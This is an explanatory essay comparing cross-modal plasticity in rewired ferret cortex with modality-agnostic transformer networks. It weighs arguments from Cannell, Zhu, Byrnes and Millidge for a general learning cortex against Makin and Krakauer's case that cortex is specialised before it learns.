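# Cross-modal cortical plasticity and modality-agnostic neural networks: what the analogy shows

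## Rewired cortex, shared architectures and the terms of the comparison

The cerebral cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and different areas of it serve different senses. The primary visual cortex (V1) receives signals from the eyes, and the primary auditory cortex (A1) receives signals from the ears. In cross-modal plasticity, an area that normally serves one sense comes to respond to another. Neuroscientists have induced this change by operating on newborn animals, and the results are now a standard argument for cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm.

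Engineers have since built an apparent parallel. They train one kind of artificial neural network, the transformer, on text, images and audio. Each of these is a modality, a kind of input with its own physical source and format, and each used to have its own specialised software. The question is whether this success makes it more likely that the cortex is general-purpose, and whether such a cortex would need another part of the brain to set its goals. Much of the answer depends on what the animals and the networks have in common, which is easy to overstate.

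### Visual input to the auditory cortex of ferrets

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. In a normal ferret, fibres from the retina run to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and to the visual part of the thalamus, which projects to V1. Signals from the ears arrive at the medial geniculate nucleus (MGN), the auditory part of the thalamus, which projects to A1. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported that they had induced retinal fibres to grow into the MGN.

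*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes surgery on ferret kits one day after birth. The surgeons destroyed the superior colliculus, so the retinal fibres lost one of their usual destinations, and cut the fibres entering the MGN, so the nucleus lost its input from the ears. Retinal fibres then grew into the MGN. The surgeons left intact the fibres that run from the MGN to A1, which at that age had not yet grown into the developing cortex. The rewiring therefore took place one stage below the cortex, and A1 received a new pattern of activity over its ordinary connections. People often describe the experiment more loosely. In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a speaker at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT said that Sur had rewired visual input into auditory cortex, and called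 this the "crude version".

The new input changed the layout of A1. The cochlea, the sound-sensing organ of the inner ear, is in effect a one-dimensional strip ordered by pitch, and A1 normally contains a map of it. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1990) found that A1 in the rewired ferrets contained a map of the two-dimensional retina instead. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) examined how single cells in the rewired A1 responded to visual stimuli.

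Sharma and colleagues then looked for a feature characteristic of visual cortex. Many cells in V1 respond best to edges at one angle. Cells that prefer the same angle lie together in patches, and the patches for all angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. The researchers showed striped gratings to adult ferrets and measured small changes in the light reflected by the cortex, which track cell activity. They also injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres, to see which cells within the cortex connected to the injected spot.

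| Measure | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of tuning to angle | Sharp | Statistically the same as V1 | No visual response in two control ferrets |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None, for the same reason |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of long-range connections | Across the brain | Across the brain | Front to back |

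The individual cells were thus as selective as those of V1, but they formed a coarser map, with larger and less regularly spaced patches. The imaging samples were small (four rewired ferrets and three normal ones), though recordings from single cells agreed with the images. Sharma and colleagues concluded that early sensory activity can shape cortical circuits "to a significant extent", and they took the remaining differences from V1 as a sign that its influence has limits.

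An orientation map shows how cells respond, but not what the animal perceives. An older doctrine holds that each sensory area produces one fixed kind of sensation, so activity in auditory cortex is always experienced as sound, whatever triggered it. Georgia State University's account of Sarah Pallas's work illustrates this with the flashes of light people see when they press gently on a closed eyelid. The doctrine predicts that a rewired ferret would perceive light as sound.

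Pallas began a behavioural test of the idea in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner, another postdoctoral researcher there, completed it. They published the results with Sur in 2000. They rerouted the retinal fibres on only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights. When they then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rerouted pathway served, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights.

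Lesions provided the control, and *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces the scores of one ferret. Before any lesion, it detected both lights and sounds well. Destroying the ordinary visual part of the thalamus made no significant difference, which means that the ferret was not relying on whatever remained of the normal route. Destroying the rewired A1 sharply reduced its detection of lights but left its detection of sounds intact. The ferrets could also tell coarse gratings from fine ones through the rerouted pathway, though with lower acuity than normal vision gives. Yuting Mao's later work in Pallas's laboratory found that visual input had compromised the auditory function that remained in the rewired cortex. Makin and Krakauer accept the findings but deny that A1 acquired a new kind of computation.

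### From Mountcastle to the "one algorithm" hypothesis

The ferret experiments bore on an older argument from anatomy. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, published the essay *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function*. Anatomists had long catalogued the differences between cortical areas, such as their thickness, the density of their cells and the extra subdivisions in one layer of V1. Mountcastle emphasized the similarities. The same layers, cell types and connections recur almost everywhere, and many of the differences are so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. He proposed that all areas perform the same basic operation, and that an area is visual or motor because of its genetically specified connections to the rest of the nervous system.

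This infers function from structure, but structure alone cannot establish function, since two identical computers can run different programs. Mountcastle also later worded his claim more cautiously than the famous version. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), he wrote that the small repeated circuits, or modules, are basically similar in design and operation within any single large entity of the brain, but may differ between entities in cell type, connectivity and even "mode of neuronal processing". He wrote that external connections group modules into entities, most obviously in the sensory and motor areas.

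Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to the theory of the brain, brought the stronger version to a wide audience in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). He cited the ferrets as evidence, along with experiments in which visual cortex from newborn rats came to process touch after being transplanted to an area for touch. He also pointed to reading, since adults have a patch of visual cortex that specialises in letters and digits, yet writing is far too recent for such an area to have evolved for it. Hawkins concluded that if the cortex uses one procedure for every sense, programmers who write edge detectors for vision and grammar rules for speech are taking the wrong approach.

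The lesson reached machine learning partly because Hawkins kept promoting it. *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014), a press profile, lists the book, a 2011 white paper, open-source algorithms and hundreds of talks at universities and at companies from Google to small start-ups. It quotes Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, as saying that Hawkins's work had "popularized the hypothesis that much of intelligence might be due to one learning algorithm". A forum post about Hawkins, *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, reports an interview in which Ng said that the idea had pushed him, as a young researcher, towards work that could lead to general artificial intelligence, though he still thought the goal far off. The post is second-hand, but it is consistent with the quotation in the profile.

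The claim changed between Mountcastle and Ng. Mountcastle wrote of a common operation, which might be something a circuit does to its input from moment to moment. Ng spoke of a common *learning* algorithm, a procedure by which a circuit changes with experience. He also hedged twice, with "much of" and "might be". The ferret experiments bear more directly on Ng's version, because they show a circuit that developed differently when its input differed.

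### How a transformer works

Ng and Hawkins were talking about the hypothesis before 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network designed for translation between languages.

The input first becomes a sequence of tokens. For text, a token is a word or a piece of a word; for an image it may be a small square patch, and for sound a short slice of the recording. An input stage turns each token into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers and adds information about the token's position. Without the position information, the network would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

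Next comes attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. From the list xᵢ that stands for token *i*, the network computes three new lists by multiplying it with learned tables of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the second token contributes to the first. In symbols, the weight of token *j* in the update of token *i* is

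aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of a query and the sum runs over all the tokens that token *i* may draw on. The weights are positive and add up to one. The network then takes the average of the values vⱼ with these weights and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to xᵢ. In the sentence "The bell startled the ferret because it was loud", the token "it" might draw heavily on "bell". Nothing in the formula depends on whether the lists came from words or from patches of a photograph.

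After attention, a small network processes each token separately and adds its own correction. Attention and this network together make one block, and a transformer stacks many blocks that have the same design but different learned numbers. When several modalities pass through the same stack, it forms a shared trunk between modality-specific input and output stages.

The learned numbers, or weights, start random, so at first the output is noise. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad an output is. For a network that predicts the next word, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. For every weight, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight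 slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples.

### Four things that modalities can share

"Modality-agnostic" means making no assumption about which modality the input comes from, and the term can describe a network's architecture, weights, learning rule or objective. In practice, a network can be agnostic in some of these respects but not others.

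Suppose an engineer builds two transformers with identical blocks, then trains one to predict the next word of a text and the other to name the object in a photograph. The networks have the same architecture but different objectives, and they end up with different weights because they learned from different data. They also use the same learning rule here, but the blocks do not require it; the engineer could have found the weights of one network by random variation and selection.

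Weights can also carry over while the objective changes. The engineer might take the trunk that learned to predict words, freeze it, and attach a new input stage for image patches and a new output stage that names objects. Text and images now pass through exactly the same numbers. Yet the loss that shaped those numbers concerned words, the loss for the new task concerns objects, and the trunk does no learning on images at all. (Shared weights do bring a shared architecture with them, at least for the part of the network in question. This is the one place where the four are not fully independent.)

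Gradient descent trains networks that have little else in common. It can train a convolutional network, whose units each take input from a small window of an image, to sort photographs, or a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, to transcribe speech.

An objective is just as portable. "Give a high probability to whatever comes next" works for text and for sound. Gradient descent can train a transformer to do this on slices of audio. For text, a programmer can build a table of word pairs without gradients, by counting how often each word follows another and dividing by the total count for the preceding word.

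The brain has rough counterparts for all four. The layers and wiring of the cortex correspond to an architecture, its synaptic strengths to weights, the rules for changing synapses to a learning rule, and the signals that mark an output as good or bad to an objective. Cortical uniformity is mainly a claim about the learning rule and, more loosely, about the architecture. Nobody supposes that an adult's V1 and A1 have the same synaptic strengths. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he believes that someone who really understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding any other, though he allows that areas may differ in their wiring, in settings such as learning speed, and in their loss functions.

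### Learning from scratch

Byrnes separates the question of whether the cortex is uniform from the question of whether it learns from scratch, since people easily confuse the two. In his sense, a system learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the organism or the task than chance, and become useful only through learning. A neural network with random weights and an empty flash drive are both examples. He asks neuroscientists to think of the whole cortex as they might think of memory. The ability to recall is very valuable, but a newborn has almost nothing to recall.

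Learning from scratch differs from starting as a blank slate. A system that learns from scratch can have a great deal built in, including its learning rule, the procedure by which it turns inputs into outputs, its large-scale wiring, and periods in which it learns faster. It will also have an inductive bias, which makes some patterns easier for it to learn than others, even before it has seen data. Nor does learning from scratch require the same learning algorithm throughout the cortex. Byrnes remarks that the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch, though he does not think it contains them.

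Learning from scratch also does not imply that behaviour comes from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately judge what a good song sounds like but has no instructions for singing one. A part of the brain that learns from scratch could learn to produce the song by trial and error, and it would still be right to call the song innate.

Plasticity is a much broader notion than learning from scratch, since it covers any lasting change in the brain under specific conditions. Byrnes mentions a circuit in the rodent hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. This circuit is in effect a counter, with perhaps one adjustable quantity and a purpose fixed in advance, and it would gain nothing from being larger. An algorithm that trains a neural network may adjust millions of quantities, and it usually does improve with size. The ferret experiments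 show that A1 is plastic on a large scale, but it takes a further argument to show that A1 was useless before it learned.

Byrnes hypothesises that the brain has a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly innate. The learning subsystem is roughly the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum, which together make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it supplies the rewards and other training signals that the learning subsystem learns from. If so, any useful behaviour that does not depend on learning must come from the steering subsystem. Byrnes gives the example of mice, whose brainstem contains a detector for approaching birds, which connects directly to a circuit for running away. He expects minor exceptions and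 is not sure how far other neuroscientists agree.

### The inference

Byrnes uses an analogy to connect cortical uniformity with learning from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If one algorithm lies behind all of these, it is most likely a learning algorithm that receives different inputs and training signals in different parts of the cortex. Artificial networks show that a learning algorithm can do this.

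1. General networks exist. Transformers with nearly the same architecture, and in some cases with the same trunk weights, learn to handle text, images and audio under the same learning rule.

2. So a general cortex is more plausible than it was before. The networks count against the objection that seeing, hearing and speaking are too different for one learner to master. This step carries a conclusion about machines over to an organ with a different history, and it needs the cortex and the networks to be alike in the right one of the four respects, the learning rule above all.

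3. So the goals of the cortex must come from outside it. A general rule for finding patterns in whatever input arrives does not by itself favour eating over starving. An engineer supplies a transformer's loss; in a brain, on this reasoning, some other part has to do the same work, and Byrnes's steering subsystem is the candidate. The "must" here is stronger than the "more plausible" in the step before it, and it assumes that a learner which is general about modalities is also neutral about ends.

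## The case that general networks make a general cortex more likely

Jacob Cannell, Alex Zhu and Steven Byrnes have each used artificial networks to reason about the cortex. All three believe that the cortex learns most of what it can do, but they use the networks for different purposes. Cannell thinks that the brain and the networks are two examples of the same kind of machine. Zhu relies only on the fact that general learners exist. Byrnes already believes in a uniform cortex on other grounds, and uses the networks to answer an objection to that view.

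### Cannell's universal learning machine

In a 2015 online essay, Cannell compared two accounts of the mind. Evolved modularity, which he associated with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, holds that much of our mental machinery is innate. On this view, learning mostly adjusts existing algorithms and supplies them with data, and any general ability to learn belongs to particular modules. The universal learning hypothesis, which Cannell defended, holds that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. Only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. He compared the library to a computer's operating system.

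Cannell defined a universal learning machine by a prior over programs (a built-in tendency to favour some programs before any data arrive), an initial utility function that scores outcomes, and a learning procedure. At each step the machine takes in an observation and adjusts its own program towards ones it expects to score well. It can also apply the learning procedure to itself, and so get better at learning. Before any experience, the machine would consist of a small amount of learning code and a large memory full of noise.

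His main evidence came from brains. Besides the ferrets, he cited a 2009 study in which people learned to use sensory feedback delivered to the tongue, and a 2011 imaging study of blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes. These people processed the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex. When a reader defended evolved modularity, Cannell replied that, at least for the cortex, the findings together were "decisive" against evolved modularity as he had defined it.

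That definition requires each cortical area to rely on complex innate circuitry for its own task. If A1 had circuitry for sound and could develop nothing else, the rewired ferrets would not have grown an orientation map there, so the evidence counts heavily against this form of the hypothesis. It does not rule out milder forms. Another reader pointed out that a cortex with general plasticity and strong genetic biases would fit the same findings. Someone else suggested that the sensory areas might be interchangeable with each other but not with the motor areas, and asked whether motor cortex had ever taken over sensory work. Cannell vaguely remembered something like this but could not name a study.

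In the essay, Cannell called the networks indirect support. By 2015, networks trained by simple general methods led the field in recognising images and speech, and could play Atari video games. These results answered a doubt from the 1980s and 1990s, when neural networks had solved only small problems and theorists expected larger networks to get stuck in poor solutions during training.

Cannell also noted that some networks develop internal features similar to those in the corresponding areas of cortex, and that many different learning algorithms reproduce cortical features when trained on suitable sensory data. He called the second finding a "computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis", but features that many algorithms produce cannot show which algorithm the cortex uses, or whether all its areas use the same one. Cannell also drew a more modest conclusion from it, that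 the data determine the structure of a general learning system. This is easier to defend, and it would hold even if different areas learned by different rules.

He also denied, in reply to a critic, having said that the brain works by deep learning. He thought the brain and the networks both belong to the broad class of universal learners. He was still likening the brain to the networks, though loosely, and he would be wrong if the cortex turned out to be a collection of specialised devices, however well the networks performed.

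### Zhu's existence proof

Zhu credits Cannell with inspiring much of his thinking, but in *How uniform is the neocortex?* he uses the networks to support a weaker claim. The neocortex is the six-layered part of the cortex and makes up most of it in humans. Zhu used to think intuitive pattern recognition was the most mysterious part of intelligence. For all he knew, recognising a picture, saying a sentence and judging a position in the board game Go might depend on entirely different processes, each arbitrarily complex. Then he learned that engineers had matched or beaten human performance at image classification, speech synthesis and Go by training networks on large amounts of data with gradient descent.

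Success at Go surprised him most. A strong player's feel for a position condenses a lot of strategic reasoning, and a small change to the board can reverse that judgement. He thought neither was true of seeing or hearing, so he had not expected methods that worked for the senses to be enough for Go.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played well even without calculating ahead, relying only on its learned intuition. Zhu cites its ratings to answer a possible objection, that Go programs also calculate ahead, which has little to do with intuition. Its network alone, picking moves without simulating any future ones, had an Elo rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European champion 5–0, had a rating of 3,144. That 89-point gap means the network alone would win about 37 per cent of games between the two. Calculating ahead still mattered a great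 deal, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185.

Zhu treats artificial networks as evidence that general learning algorithms exist, which raises the probability that the cortex uses one, even before anyone looks at the cortex. Given that such algorithms exist, he thinks the simplest explanation for why the cortex adapts so readily to new inputs is that it uses one of them. He says explicitly that he does not think the cortex is doing what artificial networks do.

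Zhu calls the method general because engineers solve most tasks with a handful of standard tools, such as convolutional networks and recurrent networks with gated memory, many of them in use since the 1990s. Engineers choose the tools, supply data, specify an objective, and then spend most of their effort on computation and adjusting details. The successes that impressed Zhu therefore shared a learning rule but differed in architecture, weights and objective. This suits an argument about the cortex, since the areas of a uniform cortex would mainly share a learning rule. But the method also includes an engineer who picks the tools and writes the objective, and Zhu does not say what does that job for a cortex.

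Zhu adds that the argument is only as strong as the analogy between the "intuition" of networks and that of people. The two might be deeply alike or different in kind, or networks might capture a small fraction of what people do. One sceptic he cites, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called deep learning a "wild oversimplification" of a cortex with hundreds of distinct areas. Zhu considers the analogy deep, but he leaves most of his reasons for later posts.

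To serve as an existence proof for a general learner like the cortex, neural networks need to cover the abilities in question, though they need not share the brain's mechanism. A method that could learn only to label photographs would provide very little evidence about whether one method could learn everything the cortex does.

### The stem-cell alternative

Zhu turned to neural networks because the evidence from brains left open a rival explanation. The genes might contain one fixed response to visual data, another to auditory data, and so on, and each patch of cortex would run whichever program matched its input. Stem cells develop in a similar way. They all start out very similar and become muscle, skin or nerve without learning to, because the signals around them determine which of their existing instructions they follow. If cortex worked like this, A1 would start the visual program when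 it received retinal signals. Skills that evolution never prepared us for, such as judging a Go board, would draw on a complicated mixture of these older abilities. This was Zhu's best guess about how the brain worked before he knew about deep learning.

The rival account, in which A1 runs a visual program, predicts the main result in the ferrets about as well as the general-learner account does. Even the coarse orientation map fits both, since it could come from a general learner with poor input or from a visual program running in tissue that does not quite suit it. The networks do not bear directly on the rival account, because training a network on photographs provides no evidence about which genes are active in A1.

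General networks remove one reason to believe that the cortex contains several programs. If seeing, speaking and playing Go needed very different machinery, the cortex would have to contain more than one. Now that one method can learn all three, several programs are no longer necessary, and Zhu prefers the simpler hypothesis. But evolution does not favor a brain because it is simple to describe. Cannell acknowledged that preloading a brain with innate algorithms has a huge advantage if those algorithms are useful in most of the situations the animal will meet. An animal that can see at birth does better than one that has to learn how, even if the second has a simpler brain design.

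Cannell thought, however, that limits on the genome favored a general cortex. Human V1 has about 200 million neurons, far too many for the genes to specify each connection. They must specify procedures that build tissue by repeating a simple pattern, so a large area need not contain more innate information than a small one. He conceded that this argument was hard to quantify, and it is weak against the stem-cell alternative. Nearly every cell carries the whole genome, so the genome needs to store each program only once, and a program for developing edge detectors could be quite short.

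A better test uses inputs that evolution can't have supplied a program for. Zhu points to blind people who use visual cortex to read Braille or process echoes. A defender of the rival view can answer that both tasks involve the layout of things in space, which the visual program already handles, but this answer becomes less convincing as the new task gets less similar to the old ones. Neural networks provide more direct evidence here. AlphaGo Zero developed good intuition about Go without any ancestral abilities to combine, so such intuition doesn't require combining them.

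Byrnes gives a different kind of reason in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. Many cortical areas receive input through tiny, numerous granule cells, each of which combines several incoming signals. He thinks that, at the finest scale, each cell receives a random selection of the nearby signals. If so, no innate program could specify in advance what a given cell's activity means, and the cells further along would have to learn it. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent connections, but Byrnes is not sure about vertebrates. If he is right about mammals, the innate programs in the stem-cell account would have to be programs for learning rather than finished detectors, and the remaining dispute would be whether the cortex has one such program or several.

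### How far the networks should move us

Zhu gives no numbers, but Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what his argument depends on. The figures here are an illustration and do not estimate anything. Let H be the hypothesis that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, and let E be the existence of simple general networks. Then

P(H|E) = P(E|H)·P(H) / [P(E|H)·P(H) + P(E|not H)·P(not H)]

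where P(H|E) is the probability of H once we know E. Suppose that before hearing of deep learning someone gave H a probability of 0.3, and thought that E was certain if H was true, so P(E|H) = 1. If E had an even chance of being true without a general cortex, the new probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.46. If E had a 0.9 chance of being true anyway, the result is about 0.32. Someone who thinks that engineers were nearly bound to find general methods, whatever the brain is like, should hardly move.

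A fact about machines can depend on the cortex because both learn the same tasks. If the cortex is a general learner, then a single method can learn to see, hear and speak, because the cortex does. If the cortex is a set of specialists, the tasks might or might not share enough structure for one method to learn them all. Most of the disagreement about P(E|not H) is therefore about how often evolution produces several specialized tools where one general tool would have worked. Zhu, who once suspected that the tasks were very different, would have chosen a low number then. A biologist who expects evolution to keep whatever worked first might choose a high one.

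P(E|H) should also be below 1. A general cortex guarantees that some general learner is possible, but that learner might not be simple, might need more computing power than engineers have, or might depend on settings that evolution tuned over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers might also have failed to find it. Lowering P(E|H) while P(E|not H) stays the same weakens the update, as the table shows for a starting probability of 0.3.

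| Chance of E if H is true | Chance of E if H is false | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

When the two chances are equal, E does not change the probability of H. In the last row, E lowers it. That would make sense only if general networks were more likely with a specialised cortex than with a general one, and it is hard to see why they would be.

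Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so an obstacle that hampers engineers equally in both cases cancels out. If slow computers reduced the chances from 1 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.3, the answer would still be 0.46. The update is weaker if the obstacle arises only when the cortex is general. For example, the cortical algorithm might be general but too intricate to copy, and the networks might have succeeded in some other way, using more data than any animal receives. A general cortex would then have done little to make the networks likely.

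The history of the field gives a weak reason to treat E as stronger evidence for H. Quanta Magazine (2025) traces artificial networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts tried to describe the human nervous system and modelled each neuron as a logical device that is either on or off. If networks owed their generality to something engineers had copied from the cortex, a general cortex would make general networks more likely, and E would be stronger evidence. But McCulloch and Pitts took a picture of the neuron from the brain, while H is about how the cortex learns.

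Repeating the update for every new modality would also be a mistake. Successes with images, speech and Go all help show whether one method can learn very different tasks, and once we know that it can, another success adds little. Someone who treated the three successes as independent evidence, each with a 0.5 chance of occurring if H is false, would reach a probability of 0.77 for H instead of 0.46.

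### One cortex with many jobs

Byrnes starts from the view that the cortex is more or less uniform, and one of his reasons is a comparison with machine learning. Some parts of the cortex have three layers and others have six or more, but anatomists can find fairly continuous gradations between them. Byrnes argues that variants of a single learning algorithm can blend like this but two unrelated algorithms could not, since there is no series of useful programs between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles. In a ResNet, an image network with many optional side branches, an engineer can shrink the branches until they disappear, and the network can still learn at every stage. The argument is suggestive, but it assumes that gradual changes in anatomy reflect gradual changes in the algorithm, so it has the same gap as Mountcastle's inference from structure to function.

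Byrnes answers the objection that no single algorithm could do all the jobs of the cortex by pointing to transformers, which learn to produce text, images, music or robot motor commands depending on their data and training signals. In an earlier post, *My computational framework for the brain*, he proposed that parts of the neocortex may likewise differ in what they learn to predict and in which training signals, if any, they receive through dopamine.

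This answer makes it possible to believe in a uniform cortex but gives no new reason to do so. Someone who thinks the cortex is a set of specialized parts can agree with everything Byrnes says about transformers. He then infers from uniformity that the cortex learns from scratch, because he sees no other way for one algorithm to end up doing so many jobs.

Machine learning suggests at least one other possibility. Engineers often begin with a network that has already learned something. Some researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex runs a learning algorithm but starts with useful connections instead of random ones. Such a cortex could be uniform without learning from scratch. Byrnes rejects the idea, and a rough calculation limits how much evolution could have stored. Beren Millidge, who moved from academic work on brain-like learning to AI safety, estimates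 in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) that the human cortex has about 16 trillion synapses. Byrnes puts the genome at under a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, which is less than one bit for every 2,000 synapses. Evolution therefore cannot have stored anything like the connections of an adult cortex. It could still have stored a rough starting pattern, and the evidence from transformers does not rule that out.

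Byrnes relies little on the evidence from transformers. He says his confidence comes mostly from years of explaining facts about the brain and behaviour on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, without hitting the dead ends he would expect if that assumption were false. Other people will find this experience harder to check than an argument from networks.

### Millidge's stronger claim

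A participant in an online debate about brains and language models quoted Millidge as writing that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". This is a much stronger claim than Zhu's argument needs, since that argument requires only that general learners exist. If it is true, we can learn how the cortex works by studying the networks, and no longer need to argue that they make a general cortex more likely.

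Millidge's posts from 2022 offer evidence that could support such a claim, though they are more guarded. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* treats each synapse as one parameter (an adjustable number) and compares areas of cortex with networks that do similar work. Millidge estimates that the language areas have 400 to 700 billion parameters. PaLM, a leading language model of the time, had 540 billion, and he judged language models to be roughly at human level, give or take a factor of ten. He also puts the language areas at about 6 per cent of the cortex, which would give them nearly 1 trillion of its 16 trillion parameters, still within that margin. He found the match surprising and took it to mean that brains and networks benefit similarly from extra parameters.

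The match does not extend to the senses. Millidge estimates that the auditory cortex has 700 billion to a trillion parameters, yet Whisper, a speech-recognition network, came close to human accuracy at transcription with 1.2 billion. The gap is larger for vision, with 3 to 5 trillion parameters in the cortex and about 900 million in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Millidge suggests that the networks may be more efficient, or that the cortex may be solving a much harder problem, such as understanding and generating video. Both suggestions are reasonable, but together they would make almost any ratio compatible with the claim that networks and cortex work alike, and one match in three is weak support for that claim.

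He writes that, to a machine-learning engineer, the brain would look like 10 to 15 semi-independent models rather than one big network. In his account, each model is specialised for a modality or function, learns from scratch and constantly exchanges information with the others, and a thin layer of built-in machinery surrounds them all. In *How to evolve a brain* (2022), which he labels mostly speculation, he adds that these parts have to learn to interpret each other's signals. He doubts that a single error signal could train the cortex and the older structures beneath it together, the way engineers train a whole transformer.

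A claim to have worked out how the cortex works should be strongest on the learning rule, but Millidge was least sure about that part. Gradient descent relies on backpropagation, which passes an error backwards through a network's layers to find each weight's share of it. Millidge thinks the brain probably does something else, and in August 2022 he wrote that "we currently have very little idea" what. He had worked on one candidate, predictive coding, in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and learns from its mistakes. Zhu favours the same theory as an account of what a uniform cortex might be doing, though he says he is confused about how much physiological evidence there is for it. Rui Ponte Costa, whose group at the University of Oxford has modelled the cortical layers, thinks they may be built for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns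 by predicting parts of its own input.

By February 2023 Millidge was more confident, writing in *Intellectual progress in 2022* that he had a pretty good idea of how the brain assigns credit for an error at a single moment. He had not yet worked out how it does so over time, when an action has consequences only later, and he described his wider picture of the brain as "pretty speculative".

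## The case that cortex is specialised before it learns

Cannell, Zhu and Byrnes all assume that a patch of cortex can take on a function it would not normally have. Makin and Krakauer deny this for both newborns and adults. In their 2023 review of ten bodies of research, from the ferrets to stroke patients and amputees, they conclude that cortex is never functionally pluripotent, meaning that no area ever has a range of unrelated functions open to it. Where an area seems to have changed its function, they argue, it already had the capacity for the new one, and experience only strengthened that capacity.

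### Three criteria for reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer dispute claims of "reorganisation", which they define as a change in the kind of work an area does, but they accept plasticity in general. They set three criteria for reorganisation. The area must respond to a new input (or, in motor cortex, produce a new output). It must perform a computation that the same area does not perform in a normal animal. And the rest of the brain must use the result to guide behaviour. In some passages they also require a change in the area's "connectional fingerprint", the external connections and internal properties that together define what it does.

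They illustrate their alternative with a stroke study in mice. Each whisker has its own small patch of touch cortex, called a barrel, and some cells in each barrel also respond to neighbouring whiskers. Researchers destroyed one barrel. If the surrounding barrels had reorganised, more of their cells should have started responding to the whisker that had lost its barrel, but the number of cells that did so did not rise. Cells that already responded to this whisker did respond more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on it.

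Some apparent takeovers may involve no change in the brain. Researchers usually map the fingers in touch cortex by assigning each point to the finger that activates it most. In one imaging study, they numbed the index finger and redrew the map with the other four, and the neighbouring fingers seemed to have taken over the index finger's area. But when they left the index finger out of the analysis of scans taken before the anaesthetic, they got a statistically identical map. The neighbouring fingers had already been activating that area, but the usual method didn't show this because it maps only the strongest response.

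### Blindness, deafness and the defence of pluripotency

Deaf cats are a more demanding test, because one sense seems to take over cortex that normally serves another. Three cats deaf from birth outperformed three hearing cats at detecting motion and at locating things at the far edge of the visual field. Researchers then temporarily deactivated parts of the deaf cats' auditory cortex by cooling them. Cooling the posterior auditory field, which hearing cats use to locate sounds, removed the deaf cats' advantage at locating things. Cooling another auditory area removed their advantage at detecting motion. Cooling A1 made no significant difference. Makin and Krakauer conclude that an area for locating things kept that function but used a different sense.

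Researchers have found the same pattern in blind people. One region of their visual cortex responds differently to the sounds of different categories of object, and the categories that produce similar responses are much the same as when sighted people look at the objects. Researchers could also extract some information about sounds from this region in sighted people, so blindness may only have amplified an existing response.

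The auditory cortex of ferrets fits this account less neatly. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, used drugs to damage the hearing of three ferrets 49 days after birth, before their auditory cortex had matured. Once the animals were grown, 72 per cent of 132 cells in the core auditory areas, which include A1, responded to touch. In hearing ferrets the figure was 1 per cent. Yet an injected tracer showed essentially the same sources of input in both groups, and Meredith and Allman suspect that touch signals enter the auditory pathway lower down, in the brainstem. That agrees with Makin and Krakauer about the wiring, since existing routes seem to carry the new signals. But with only one touch-responsive cell in a hundred at the start, it is a stretch to say that A1 was already processing touch. (The study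 did not test whether the ferrets made any use of these responses.)

Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, draws the opposite conclusion from blindness. In a 2017 article she proposed that human cortical areas are pluripotent at birth, "capable of assuming a broad range of unrelated cognitive functions". Her best evidence is that in people blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex are active during tasks involving language, number and memory. An area that locates things can switch from sound to sight and keep the same function, but it is hard to name a function that detecting edges and processing grammar have in common.

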